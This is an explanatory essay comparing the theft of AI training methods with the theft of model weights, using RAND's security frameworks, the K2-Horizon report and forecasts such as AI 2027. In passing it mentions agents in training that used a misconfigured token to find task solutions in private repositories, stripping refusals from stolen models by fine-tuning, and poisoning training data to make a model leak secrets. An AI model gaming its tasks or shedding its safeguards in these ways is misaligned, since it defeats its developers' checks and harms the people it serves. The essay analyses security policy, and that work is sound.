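# Theft of AI Training Methods Compared with Theft of Model Weights

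## What can be stolen from an AI developer

A company that builds large AI models has two things worth stealing, its finished models and its methods for making more. A finished model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. The methods are more scattered, and consist of source code, data-processing rules, tables of settings, records of experiments and the skill of the staff. Theft of either can lead to proliferation, the spread of a capability to actors who did not have it.

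Most developers keep their methods secret, so the clearest inventory comes from one that published them. In November 2026 the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, part of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, released six language models and nearly everything used to make them. The technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), lists 21.6 terabytes of training data, 17 code repositories and the logs of 58 training runs. The largest model has 375 billion weights, also called parameters, and uses about 23 billion of them for any one piece of text. It competes with strong open models but not with the best closed ones, so a leading company presumably has more material of this kind.

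Releases this complete are rare, even among developers who let anyone download their models. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about training. In 27 of them, the developer had published the weights but few of the resources for rebuilding the model, so a person could legally hold the weights and still not know how to make the model. Of those 27, 23 disclosed the size of the training data, and none disclosed the training code or the share of data from each subject area. The lack of code is partly a result of how the releases were grouped, since access to code was one of the grouping criteria. The lack of data shares is stronger evidence that developers rarely disclose them, because only three of the 14 fully open releases did so.

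### From raw text to a working model

A data pipeline is the code, rules and suppliers that collect, filter, label, generate and mix training data. The K2 engineers collected text from web crawls, Wikipedia, scientific papers, legal documents and code, removed duplicates, and used three automatic classifiers to score the quality of some 7.75 billion web documents. Other AI models then wrote about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of synthetic text, including worked solutions to some 250 million mathematics problems.

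Much of a pipeline's value lies in small rules that engineers wrote after mistakes. In early runs, the K2 engineers barely checked their transcripts of AI agents at work, and the resulting model often invented tools that did not exist. They had a simple validation program from their previous model, and they added checks to it as they found corrupted examples. One transcript passed every check even though its agent had repeated the same useless action 819 times. A thief who took only the raw web pages would have to discover such problems again.

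Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and the K2 pipeline relies on it heavily. Microsoft AI (2026), which set out to build its model MAI-Thinking-1 without borrowing capability from other models, describes distillation as faster but says it yields a less steerable model. Distillation requires access to the other model's outputs, but not to its weights or its developer's methods.

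When people supply or grade the examples, the developer also writes labelling instructions that define a good answer. When a model does the labelling, the instructions go in its prompt. A few paragraphs of such text can shape billions of tokens. For one K2 dataset, a "teacher" model was given the correct answer to a problem and told to ask a "student" model probing questions without ever revealing the answer.

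The data mix sets how much of each kind of text goes into training. In *K2-Horizon*, the team compared three candidate mixes, each a list of seven percentages, by training 33 small models on each. In direct tests at 1.5 billion parameters, the mix with the most instruction-style examples scored best and the mix with the most web text scored worst. The order reversed when the team extrapolated from its small runs to a model of about 32 billion parameters. It chose the web-heavy mix, with 36.8% web text, and later adjusted it by a few points. A thief who copied the seven percentages would get the result of about a hundred training runs. The benefit would be limited, though, because the predicted gap between the best and worst mix was about two points on a benchmark average, and the team credits new and more diverse data with larger gains.

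Pretraining comes next and uses most of the compute, the processing power that goes into a model. The model is trained to predict the next token, and the flagship was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. The training recipe is the set of choices that define the run: architecture, data mix, settings, order of stages and, later, the design of rewards. The flagship's main numerical settings fit on two rows of a table. The team got some of them from other people's publications. For example, it started with the batch size of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and halved it after small-scale tests.

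Infrastructure code makes thousands of chips work on one model and recovers the job when hardware fails. The K2 version splits the model across the eight chips in each server, spreads the data over the remaining servers and saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the model, about every 250 steps. Such code is written for a particular kind of cluster, but a thief with different machines can sometimes adapt it with little work. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes a run that moved between two generations of Google chips after one slight adjustment. Moving to another vendor's chips could take much more work.

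Logs record how each training run went, and the failures in them may be worth as much as the successes. Marin, an open AI project, published a retrospective on a 32-billion-parameter model whose loss, the measure of its prediction error, kept spiking. The engineers limited the size of each update, skipped suspicious steps, rebuilt part of the training state and swapped the algorithm that adjusts the weights, but none of these fixed the problem. After 80,000 training steps they added QK-Norm, a component that keeps certain internal values in range, and the spikes disappeared. Anyone with that log can skip the failed fixes and go straight to QK-Norm.

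Post-training makes the pretrained model useful. For the flagship model, the K2 engineers trained separate versions in five domains, such as search and tool use. Each version attempted tasks in a test environment, a grading program scored the results, and training strengthened the behavior that led to success. The engineers then merged the versions into one.

Reward and grading code contains decisions that are easy to get wrong. For instance, if a test environment crashes, a naive grader records a failure and teaches the model to avoid a good approach. The K2 code discards the whole group of attempts at that task, because long attempts are more likely to crash and comparing only the remaining ones would skew the result. Developers also have to keep the model from finding the answers. For a time, a misconfigured access token let agents in training find task solutions in the team's private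 repositories.

At the last stage, serving, the developer copies the weights to the machines that answer users. The flagship's weights occupy 758 gigabytes, so they fit on one of the team's servers, which has eight chips with a total of 1,128 gigabytes of memory. Pretraining took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. The same server would need around twenty years to perform them at 40% of its rated speed.

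The table lists what can be stolen, with sizes from *K2-Horizon*. Developers do not usually publish their access lists, so the fourth column is inferred from who needs each item to do their job.

| Item | Size | Where it sits | Who works with it | What else a recipient needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 21.6 TB | Bulk storage near the cluster | Data engineers, some suppliers | A recipe and a training cluster |
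| Data pipeline | About ten code repositories | Code servers, engineers' machines | Data engineers | Raw data, computing time, often other models to write text |
| Data mix | Seven percentages | Settings files, slides, memory | Most pretraining staff | Comparable datasets and a training cluster |
| Labelling instructions and prompts | Pages of text | Documents, suppliers' systems | Data staff, contractors | Labellers or a strong teacher model |
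| Infrastructure code | A few repositories | Code servers, the cluster | Engineers in many teams | Similar chips and people to maintain it |
| Reward and grading code | A few repositories, plus tasks | Code servers, test environments | Post-training staff | A pretrained model and chips for many attempts |
| Experiment logs | 58 runs | Shared dashboards | Most research staff | Researchers who can interpret them |
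| Weights | 758 GB (flagship), 2.2 GB (smallest) | Cluster storage, serving machines | Training and serving engineers | For the flagship, one large server |

### Know-how that stays in people's heads

The table omits tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by doing the work and cannot fully write down, because it is not stored in a file. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's phrase for it: "we can know more than we can tell".

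*K2-Horizon* gives an example in its account of an unstable training run. Near step 199,555 of the flagship model's first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The software went back to the checkpoint at step 199,500 and tried again. Of six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked there. The run got past that point only after going back to step 196,000, and the problem then recurred at a later step. At one point the software restarted from the same checkpoint more than forty times before a rollback to an earlier one got the run moving. The team deliberately set no automatic limit on these restarts, because repeated failures at one step signal that an engineer should investigate and decide how far back to go.

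Developers have no agreed rule for responding to a loss spike during training. *COPUS* (2026) reports that the engineers behind PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, went back about 100 steps and skipped the data that had preceded the spike, while those training OPT lowered the learning rate, which governs how far each step moves the weights. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a different policy for the K2 Team's previous model, which was to let narrow spikes pass and intervene only for wide ones. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) cites a finding that the same data did not reproduce the spikes when engineers replayed it from other checkpoints, which suggests that bad data alone did not cause them. Experienced people can also read the same loss curve differently. When Marin posted its spiky loss chart, some outsiders said the run would fail and others thought it was probably fine.

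Some tacit knowledge about training spreads by word of mouth. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* is one listener's write-up of a single conversation about why big runs fail. Better training recipes can also make this knowledge less necessary. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that trained on 17 trillion tokens without a loss spike, and the Marin engineers adopted QK-Norm late, though it was already a published technique. The need for tacit knowledge therefore still hinders a thief, but less so as practitioners build what they have learned into standard components.

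### Algorithmic insights

RAND, an American research organisation, published a security framework for model weights in 2024 and extended it to methods two years later. The second report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines algorithmic insights as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance, deployability or similar qualities. The definition covers ideas and their practical implementation, at any stage from pretraining to serving. It excludes weights, raw datasets, compute and public machine-learning knowledge, unless a developer has built that knowledge into something proprietary. Weights and insights are not fully separate, since someone who has the weights can discover some of the innovations behind them.

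Six properties distinguish one insight from another, and the first four bear on how hard it is to protect:

- Size: how much information the insight contains. A person can memorise seven percentages but not a pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code.
- Access: how many people must know it to do their work.
- Medium: where it resides, whether in code, documents, slides or someone's head. A training recipe is often in all of them at once.
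- Observability: whether outsiders can infer it from the product. A model's speed and answers may hint at its architecture, while a subtle training trick may leave no outward sign.
- Transferability: how well it works on other models, chips and tasks.
- Shelf life: how long it keeps its value before something better supersedes it or someone else discovers it independently. This can be weeks or years, and the idea applies equally to stolen weights.

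### Recipients and tests

The value of a stolen item depends on who receives it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a training recipe is valuable only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out, though a recipient without them might sell it or use it to close one particular gap. Three kinds of recipient cover most of the range. A rival developer with large compute already trains big models and employs people who have rescued failing training runs, so it can try a stolen technique in its next model. A state with little compute may have capable engineers but lacks the chips for a large training run, although it could find enough to run a finished model. A small group seeking misuse has a few people and perhaps one server. It can run stolen weights if they fit on its hardware, and some post-training techniques need few enough resources that it can apply them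 to models anyone can download.

One way to compare the theft of weights with the theft of methods is by how far each spreads capability, meaning who can now do something they could not do before, how soon, and for how long. For methods, a useful unit is the compute multiplier, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for the same result. Effective compute is physical compute times this multiplier, so a developer with 1,000 chips and a method with a multiplier of three can do what would otherwise take 3,000 chips. According to an estimate cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a stolen method with a multiplier of two is equivalent to roughly eight months of ordinary progress. A theft that helps a rival should also shorten its frontier lag, the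 time between the first model anywhere to reach a capability and the rival's own first model to match it.

The other test is how likely anyone is to notice the theft. Someone may notice while the item is being copied out, which is more likely for 758 gigabytes of weights than for a data mix that fits in a text message. Someone may also notice afterwards, if another party releases a model that carries a recognisable trace of the stolen item.

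## Arguments about which theft gives a rival more

### The case for weights

The best-known argument for prioritizing the security of weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo's team at RAND. The report argues that weights combine everything a developer has to pay for: compute, training data, better algorithms and the work of putting them together. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights needs only the architecture, which can possibly be inferred from them, and enough compute to run the model. The report estimates that running the model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

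*Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview in which Nevo argued that stealing a model saves the thief more than the cost of training, because the thief also avoids paying for staff and infrastructure. Nevo added that the developer can no longer monitor how the model is used, and that the thief can remove its refusals by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training. Nevo's main worry was this kind of misuse, more than competition between countries.

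RAND also focused on weights because they looked easier to defend. Many employees need to know a model's architecture, which is a small amount of information, but few need to read the full weights. This is a good reason to begin security work with weights, but it isn't evidence that stealing them does more damage than stealing training methods.

A thief learns much less from the weights file about how to build the next model. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post he describes as hastily written, Dave Banerjee argues that weights reveal the architecture "but not much else". For instance, someone who stole the K2 flagship's weights could count its layers but could not find the seven percentages of its data mix or the rule for discarding attempts after a crash. Banerjee makes an exception for a model trained on its developer's internal documents, since it might repeat the secrets in them.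 He also suspects that anyone able to steal the weights would get many of the methods too.

Weights can still help a thief build new models. The K2 engineers used other models to write synthetic training text. A thief could do the same with a stolen model, and the developer could not limit or monitor its use. Models trained on that text would retain some of the value of the stolen weights.

### The case for methods

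In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that methods needed protection more urgently than weights. He estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year. These gains compound over several years, so he thought the American labs' secrets could be worth as much as a cluster 10 to 100 times larger. By comparison, he guessed that US export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' compute costs about threefold.

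Aschenbrenner also argued that stolen methods could give a rival more than efficiency. He expected developers to run short of training text, a limit he called the data wall, and thought they would need new methods such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data to get past it. A rival without those methods could not get past it however many chips it had. The labs were already working on them in 2024, several years before he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He therefore wanted the strictest security for methods years before weights needed it, and conceded that stealing GPT-4 without its training methods would do little for China. He also forecast that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, which is hard to check because a successful leak may leave no public trace.

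Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar point when he spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Ukrainska Pravda's *Anthropic asks the US government to protect American AI companies*. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that security for algorithmic secrets is probably more neglected than security for weights. That may be a reason to put additional security spending into protecting methods, but it is little evidence of how much a thief would gain from them.

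In RAND's second report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a weights file gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability", whereas an insight gives a "generative advantage" that the adversary can apply to successive generations of models. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards. Their lead over everyone else would have lasted only until the inventors published. The report does not estimate the value of any particular theft.

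### A worked example

A simple calculation gives a sense of the size. Suppose better methods add a compute multiplier of *a* each year. A recipe that is *m* months ahead of the thief's own then multiplies the thief's effective compute by

*a*^(*m*/12)

For a recipe six months ahead, the multiplier is 1.7 if *a* is 3, the rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use. It is 2.4 if *a* is 6, an estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

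Converting this into time also requires the growth rate of physical compute, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put at about fivefold a year for training frontier models. If *a* is 3, effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year and takes about 2.4 months to grow by a factor of 1.7. A rival six months behind in both methods and chips would therefore recover 2.4 months by stealing the recipe. The other 3.6 months of the gap come from the leader's larger cluster, which the thief would still lack.

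More generally, stealing the recipe closes the share of the gap that comes from methods. If physical compute grows *c*-fold a year, that share is log *a* / log(*a* × *c*). The table shows how the result changes for a recipe six months ahead.

| Yearly gain from methods (*a*) | Yearly growth in training compute (*c*) | Compute multiplier | Months of frontier progress recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
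| 6 | 5 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 1 (no growth) | 1.7 | 6.0 |

A rival six months behind the frontier catches up on the day it steals the weights. The advantage then shrinks as the rival's own models improve. If they improve at the frontier's pace, they match the stolen model after six months, and it is no longer useful as a product.

The two thefts can be roughly compared by adding up the advantage each gives over time. The stolen weights start six months ahead of the thief's best model, and that lead falls steadily to zero over six months. The average advantage is three months, held for six months, for a total of 18. The recipe gives no advantage until the thief has trained a new model with it. Suppose that takes three months, and that every later model is then 2.4 months better than it would otherwise have been. The recipe's total passes 18 about ten and a half months after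 the theft.

That result assumes that the thief's researchers build on the recipe and stay ahead of where they would have been without it. If they would have found the same techniques within six months anyway, and the theft does not speed up their later work, the recipe's advantage also fades to zero. Its total is then less than 2, and the weights are worth more by a wide margin. The comparison therefore depends more on whether a stolen method permanently advances the thief's research than on whether *a* is 3 or 6.

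Aschenbrenner's much larger figures require a longer lead. At his rate of improvement, a recipe has to be two years ahead to be worth a tenfold larger cluster, and four years ahead to be worth a hundredfold larger one. Even with *a* at 6, a tenfold gain takes about 15 months. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets. But Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, judged that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main area of competition. The formula leaves out the breakthroughs that worried Aschenbrenner most, because no finite multiplier can describe a method that achieves something no amount of extra compute could.

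### Methods need compute and skill

A stolen training method is of little use to a rival without the compute and skill to carry it out. The formula probably understates this limitation because it treats a method as equally useful at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes the same assumption in its main estimate and lacks the data to test whether usefulness varies with scale.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues give reasons to doubt it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier study had estimated that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but at small scale they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. They attribute most of the difference to a few changes that help more as training runs grow. If they are right, a thief with few chips would get much less than 1.7 from a recipe that gives the leader 1.7. Their evidence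 is partly extrapolated from experiments on very small models and covers methods from before 2023, so newer techniques may behave differently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which better algorithms stop helping once they outrun the available training compute.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues offer the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of methods making up for a shortage of hardware. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several benchmarks, reportedly with about a tenth of the compute and budget. However, DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million covered only the final run, and the report cites an estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. The case is good evidence that methods help a developer with a large cluster catch up with one with a larger cluster, but little evidence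 of how much they would help someone with a few dozen chips.

### Ageing and open models

The value of either theft also depends on what the thief could download legally. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. For cyber capabilities, the gap was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, so public scores may understate the gap.

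In the worked example, the thief's own models are six months behind the frontier, but the thief could download an open model that is only four months behind. Compared with that download, stolen weights would gain the thief four months instead of six. The stolen recipe would lose a larger share of its benefit, because it would bring the thief's own models to 3.6 months behind, only 0.4 months better than the open model. A rival whose models already beat the open ones would keep the full benefit of the recipe.

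These gaps make some claims about weights look too strong. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that adversaries who steal weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage", and Nevo also spoke of years in the 2024 interview. A thief who can download an open model four months behind the frontier cannot gain years by stealing the weights of a model that is already on sale. The claim is more plausible for an unreleased model, or if the leading open developers stop publishing their weights.

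When Rodriguez asked whether stolen weights lose their value once a better model appears, Nevo answered that it depends on the thief's purpose. Ageing matters in a contest between countries, but much less to someone who wants to use a dangerous capability once, because the stolen model can still do what it could on the day of the theft. Open models weaken this reply somewhat, since one may reach the same capability a few months later. But open developers can take precautions before release, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that stolen closed weights would carry risks similar to those of open weights, potentially without any of the mitigations.

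### Brundage's case for concentrating on weights

Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote his essay against "security doomers", people who think developers cannot protect AI from capable states, or could do so only by slowing their research too much. He largely agrees with them about methods, since an employee can remember an algorithmic secret and pass it on in a sentence or two. He is more hopeful about weights because they are large and hardly anyone, even inside the company, needs direct access to them. A developer can therefore design a data centre that lets out the model's answers but not its weights. He compares weights to the private keys behind secure internet traffic, which their owners use constantly and routinely protect from theft.

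Brundage then argues that losing the methods would be tolerable. They are valuable because they lead to better weights or better use of weights, but only when someone uses them on computing hardware, which governments can control relatively well. He adds that most hardware is used to run models rather than train them. If the leader keeps its best weights and its rivals are short of chips, a leaked technique does limited harm.

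He also answers the objection that rivals can copy a model cheaply without stealing it. Even if DeepSeek distilled R1 from OpenAI's o1, he writes, R1 still fell short of OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks. He expects there will always be some weights that cost too much to reproduce or contain data too sensitive to lose.

Brundage's argument is strong when the thief cannot train large models, but weaker when a rival already has a large cluster. Such a rival can use stolen methods to train its own model, however well the victim guards the original weights. Running stolen weights also takes hardware, so chip controls limit what a thief gains from either theft. Brundage thinks some secrets are worth protecting for a time. His conclusion is mainly about where a large joint security effort would achieve most, so methods could still be worth more than weights to some thieves.

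### Stealing a model that does research

The distinction between weights and methods becomes less clear if a model can do AI research. Aschenbrenner, who saw little point in stealing GPT-4, wrote that he worried most about the theft of an automated AI researcher, which China could use to develop new methods at once, even if it had been far behind. Banerjee makes the same point with a hypothetical unreleased model that speeds up its developer's research fivefold. A rival that stole and ran the model could speed up its own research by the same factor.

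If *a* is 3, six months of ordinary research improves methods by a factor of 1.7. At five times the speed, the same six months would yield a factor of about 16, far more than any recipe in the worked example, and the thief would be producing the new methods itself. Nobody has measured such a speed-up for a thief, and several things could reduce it. The stolen model needs chips to run on and more chips to test its ideas, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that even a leap in algorithms will not bring arbitrarily large advances without the training compute to use them. The original developer also still has the same model, probably with more hardware, so the theft could shrink its lead without reversing it.

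In *Security Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) considers methods much harder to protect than weights. Yet in the scenario China remains about six months behind the United States until early 2027, and closes much of the gap only when it steals the weights of the leading American model. This is a forecast and not evidence, but it shows how someone can consistently believe both that methods leak more easily and that the theft of weights would matter more.

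### What each recipient gains

A rival developer with large compute has the most to gain from methods, since it can already carry them out and build on them. It can make less use of stolen weights. Banerjee points out that a developer could recognise its own model if a thief offered it to the public, so the rival would probably keep the model for internal work, such as research or teaching other models. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that even an undetected thief might gain little if the compute needed to run a model at its best rises a hundredfold while training compute levels off, because most of the cost would then come from running the model. Methods are worth more to this rival provided that they stay useful for close to a year, but weights are worth more if the methods would soon have become common knowledge or if the stolen model greatly speeds up research.

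A state with little compute would gain more from stealing weights than from stealing a recipe, unless it expects to acquire a large cluster soon or can trade the recipe to someone who has one. Suppose it has a hundredth of the leader's training compute and methods six months behind. On the assumptions of the worked example, the best model it could train is about 23 months behind the frontier. A stolen recipe would reduce that gap to about 20 months, and would help less if it works best at large scale. Either way, the state could already download a better open model, one only four months behind. Stolen weights would bring it to the frontier, though it could run far fewer copies than the developer. *Scaling inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that when models are expensive to run, the country with the most chips may come out ahead even after a theft.

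Most pretraining methods are worthless to a small group seeking to misuse AI. This group, too, would otherwise use an open model, so stolen weights would give it a dangerous capability perhaps four to seven months early, on Epoch AI's figures, and it could remove any safeguards. Rising running costs could make the stolen model too expensive to use. *Scaling inference* argues that terrorist groups would struggle to pay for much output from an expensive model, while Ord thinks a group that needs only a few answers could afford to have a model reason for longer about each. At RAND's 2024 price, a task that takes 10,000 tokens costs five cents, and a hundred times as much reasoning would cost five dollars. Ord's view therefore seems more plausible for a handful of questions, as long as the group can get a suitable server. The methods that could be as useful to this group as weights are cheap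 post-training techniques that work on open models, such as fine-tuning. If one of these gave an open model the missing capability, the group would not need to steal the weights.

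## What security experts and forecasters say about ease of theft

The comparison so far has assumed that the theft succeeds. Two works draw on security experts to judge how hard each theft would be: RAND's July 2026 study of algorithmic insights, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, and Dean's April 2025 forecast for the AI 2027 scenario. Both conclude that methods are harder to protect than weights. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if the two works were independent, but Dean took his attacker categories from RAND's 2024 report on weights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite his forecast, and Sella Nevo worked on both RAND reports.

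### How the experts rated attacks

The RAND study is based mainly on a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended, ten more took part asynchronously, and the researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. Four participants specialised in security engineering, four in security leadership, three in hardware security and three in attacks that use human sources. Only one had AI research listed as an area of expertise, so the panel probably knew more about how secrets leak than about which ones would help a rival.

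Participants judged, yes or no, whether each kind of attack was feasible for attackers of different abilities. The researchers pooled the answers into a five-point scale and compared them with similar ratings for defences, to find where a proposed level of protection was too weak or too strong. A high score means that many of the experts thought an attack could work. It does not measure the probability of success, the number of past thefts, or the harm a theft would do.

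The study describes the main results in words but does not give the scores, and the appendix it cites for them does not include any. RAND's 2024 report had a table of capability scores for attacks on weights. Without a similar table for attacks on methods, outsiders cannot compare theft of methods with theft of weights attack by attack.

### Routes to methods and to weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort 44 kinds of attack into nine categories, including stolen passwords, compromised suppliers and physical break-ins. They took 38 from the 2024 framework for model weights and added six for training methods. Two of the additions are former employees taking knowledge with them and conversations designed to draw out secrets. Three involve watching or listening from outside a building, through a device hidden inside it or over someone's shoulder. In the sixth, an attacker tampers with training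 data so that a model later leaks information.

Most of these additions work because a valuable method can be small enough to glimpse or overhear. An attacker who wants weights might learn a password by watching a screen, but would still have to get into the system and copy the file out.

The participants worried most about human sources. Employees can unknowingly give away a secret in a conference talk or at a party, and a former employee may not realise that something they know is proprietary. The experts also judged that even the least capable attackers could carry out several kinds of attack, because these exploit the defender's mistakes, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. Three of the participants specialised in human sources, which may have raised that category's ranking, but the researchers report overwhelming agreement that insiders and human sources are among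 the main risks.

Tests in real offices give some support. In experiments at 46 companies in eight countries in 2016, cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, white-hat hackers captured sensitive information just by looking in 91% of attempts, and in 49% they needed less than 15 minutes. The experiments counted all kinds of sensitive information, so they do not measure how often a visitor to an AI company would see a useful training method.

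Weights are simpler to defend than methods. From the second level of the 2024 framework upward, developers keep weights only on servers, not laptops, which rules out many attacks on staff devices. Developers cannot confine methods in the same way, because researchers have to read the code, discuss the results and remember both.

### Five attackers and five levels of protection

The framework pairs each of five attacker classes with a level of protection that should stop it. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it, and each level of protection for methods also includes the measures for weights at the same level.

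| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget | Examples of what it adds for methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some security skill, for several days | $1,000 | Monitoring of staff computers |
| 2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | $10,000 | Sharing only with those who need to know, exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals for several months, or an insider | $1 million | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices |
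| 4 | 100 specialists with a state's resources, for a year | $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, two-person access, travel approval |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with a state's resources, for years | $1 billion | Isolated buildings, security-cleared staff, no remote work |

A developer can choose different levels for weights and methods, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for methods. The definition of level 5 is more tentative than the others. Systems at levels 1 to 4 can "likely" stop the attacker specified for their level, while a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

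### What compartmentalization costs researchers

Compartmentalization, the central idea of the framework, means dividing secrets among separate groups so that no single person or stolen account exposes them all. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary company where one team has found a training recipe that needs much less compute than competitors use. Dr. Chen, who works on data at the company, wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data.

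Without any compartments, Dr. Chen asks a colleague, who pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. At level 1, the company encrypts and logs its messages, but she can still read all of the other team's files, and so can anyone who steals an employee's password.

At level 2 she asks her manager, who asks the leader of the other team. The leader sends a summary of how the data mix affects efficiency but leaves out the recipe. This adds little more than some waiting, and an attacker who takes over her account now gets only the summary.

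At level 3, the two teams have codenames and separate confidentiality agreements. A researcher cleared for the recipe writes a summary that leaves out its techniques and settings, then sends it through a channel that logs the transfer. The channel also raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything. At level 4, two people must approve the request. Dr. Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that identifies her, and her computer tracks any document she bases on it.

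By level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through an office whose staff aren't allowed to see technical content. Two researchers prepare the answer in their own secure building, and a security officer reviews it. She then receives it on a storage device handed over under a two-person rule.

Besides taking time, the summary may omit facts Dr. Chen needs, because its writer has to guess what matters and may not know Dr. Chen's work. Dr. Chen cannot check what was left out. For example, a summary based only on the K2 team's small models could have recommended the wrong data mix for a large one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, but they do not estimate how much compartments would slow research.

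The stricter levels also affect employees' private lives. At level 4, staff with access to the most sensitive material must report relationships that could expose them to pressure. The company reviews publications, restricts foreign travel, and screens people as they leave secure workspaces. It also bans AI coding assistants that send code to outside vendors. Level 5 may require staff to live on or beside the site, and it limits some insights to people cleared by a single country, which would exclude many foreign researchers. Preparing such facilities and vetting the staff can take years and may involve government help.

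The experts broadly agreed about levels 1 and 2 and about the need for compartments. They disagreed about physical defences such as soundproofing and shielding against stray radio signals. Most experts from intelligence agencies considered these essential against states, while some with backgrounds in conventional cybersecurity doubted they were necessary or worth the money.

The experts also argued about security measures that would hurt productivity. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether a given company's methods were valuable enough to justify the disruption. The workshop could not settle this because it did not estimate the value of any methods.

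### The AI 2027 forecast

Dean turned the levels into numerical tests. A company reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95% chance of withstanding an attempt by the matching attacker to steal its best model within two months. For secrets, his word for methods, the test covers the 10 kilobytes (KB) of text that would have been most useful to a rival in the past month. The company passes if it has a 95% chance of losing no more than 1 KB of that text (roughly 170 words of English) to the matching attacker.

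The test for secrets is stricter because a company fails it by losing just over a tenth of a month's best information, while a thief of weights has to get the whole file. Some of the difference in difficulty comes from these definitions. A thief of secrets would also miss anything too long for the list, such as a whole data pipeline.

Dean writes that stealing secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, and gives the amounts as 1 KB and 2 terabytes a month. Those amounts differ by a factor of two billion. The mistake does not affect his argument, because data limits that would stop 2 terabytes would not stop 1 KB, or even the 2 megabytes that a factor of a million would imply. He adds in a note that a company could offset some of this disadvantage by guarding secrets more carefully.

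As a second argument, he estimated that in late 2024 about 1,000 employees of the leading American company had broad access to its methods and could probably reproduce some from memory. The table gives his forecast for that company, which the scenario calls OpenBrain.

| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security level for weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
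| Security level for secrets | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Staff with access to recent secrets | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, leaking to the other side | 5 | 10 | 20 | 1 | 0 |

In this forecast, the two security levels never differ by more than one. In December 2026, that one level means that a criminal group with $1 million, or a disgruntled employee, could steal methods but would probably fail to steal weights. A leading state could plausibly steal either. If the forecast is right, the difference in difficulty matters most for mid-range attackers and much less for the states that RAND and Dean worry about most.

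Dean assumed that 0.5% of staff with access were compromised in 2024, rising to 1% in 2026. He based the first figure loosely on the number of spies among the thousand most important employees of the Manhattan Project. If each person independently has a 0.5% chance of being compromised, a group of 1,000 almost certainly includes at least one who is, and a group of 100 has a 39% chance of including one. Giving fewer people access therefore reduces the risk a lot but doesn't eliminate it.

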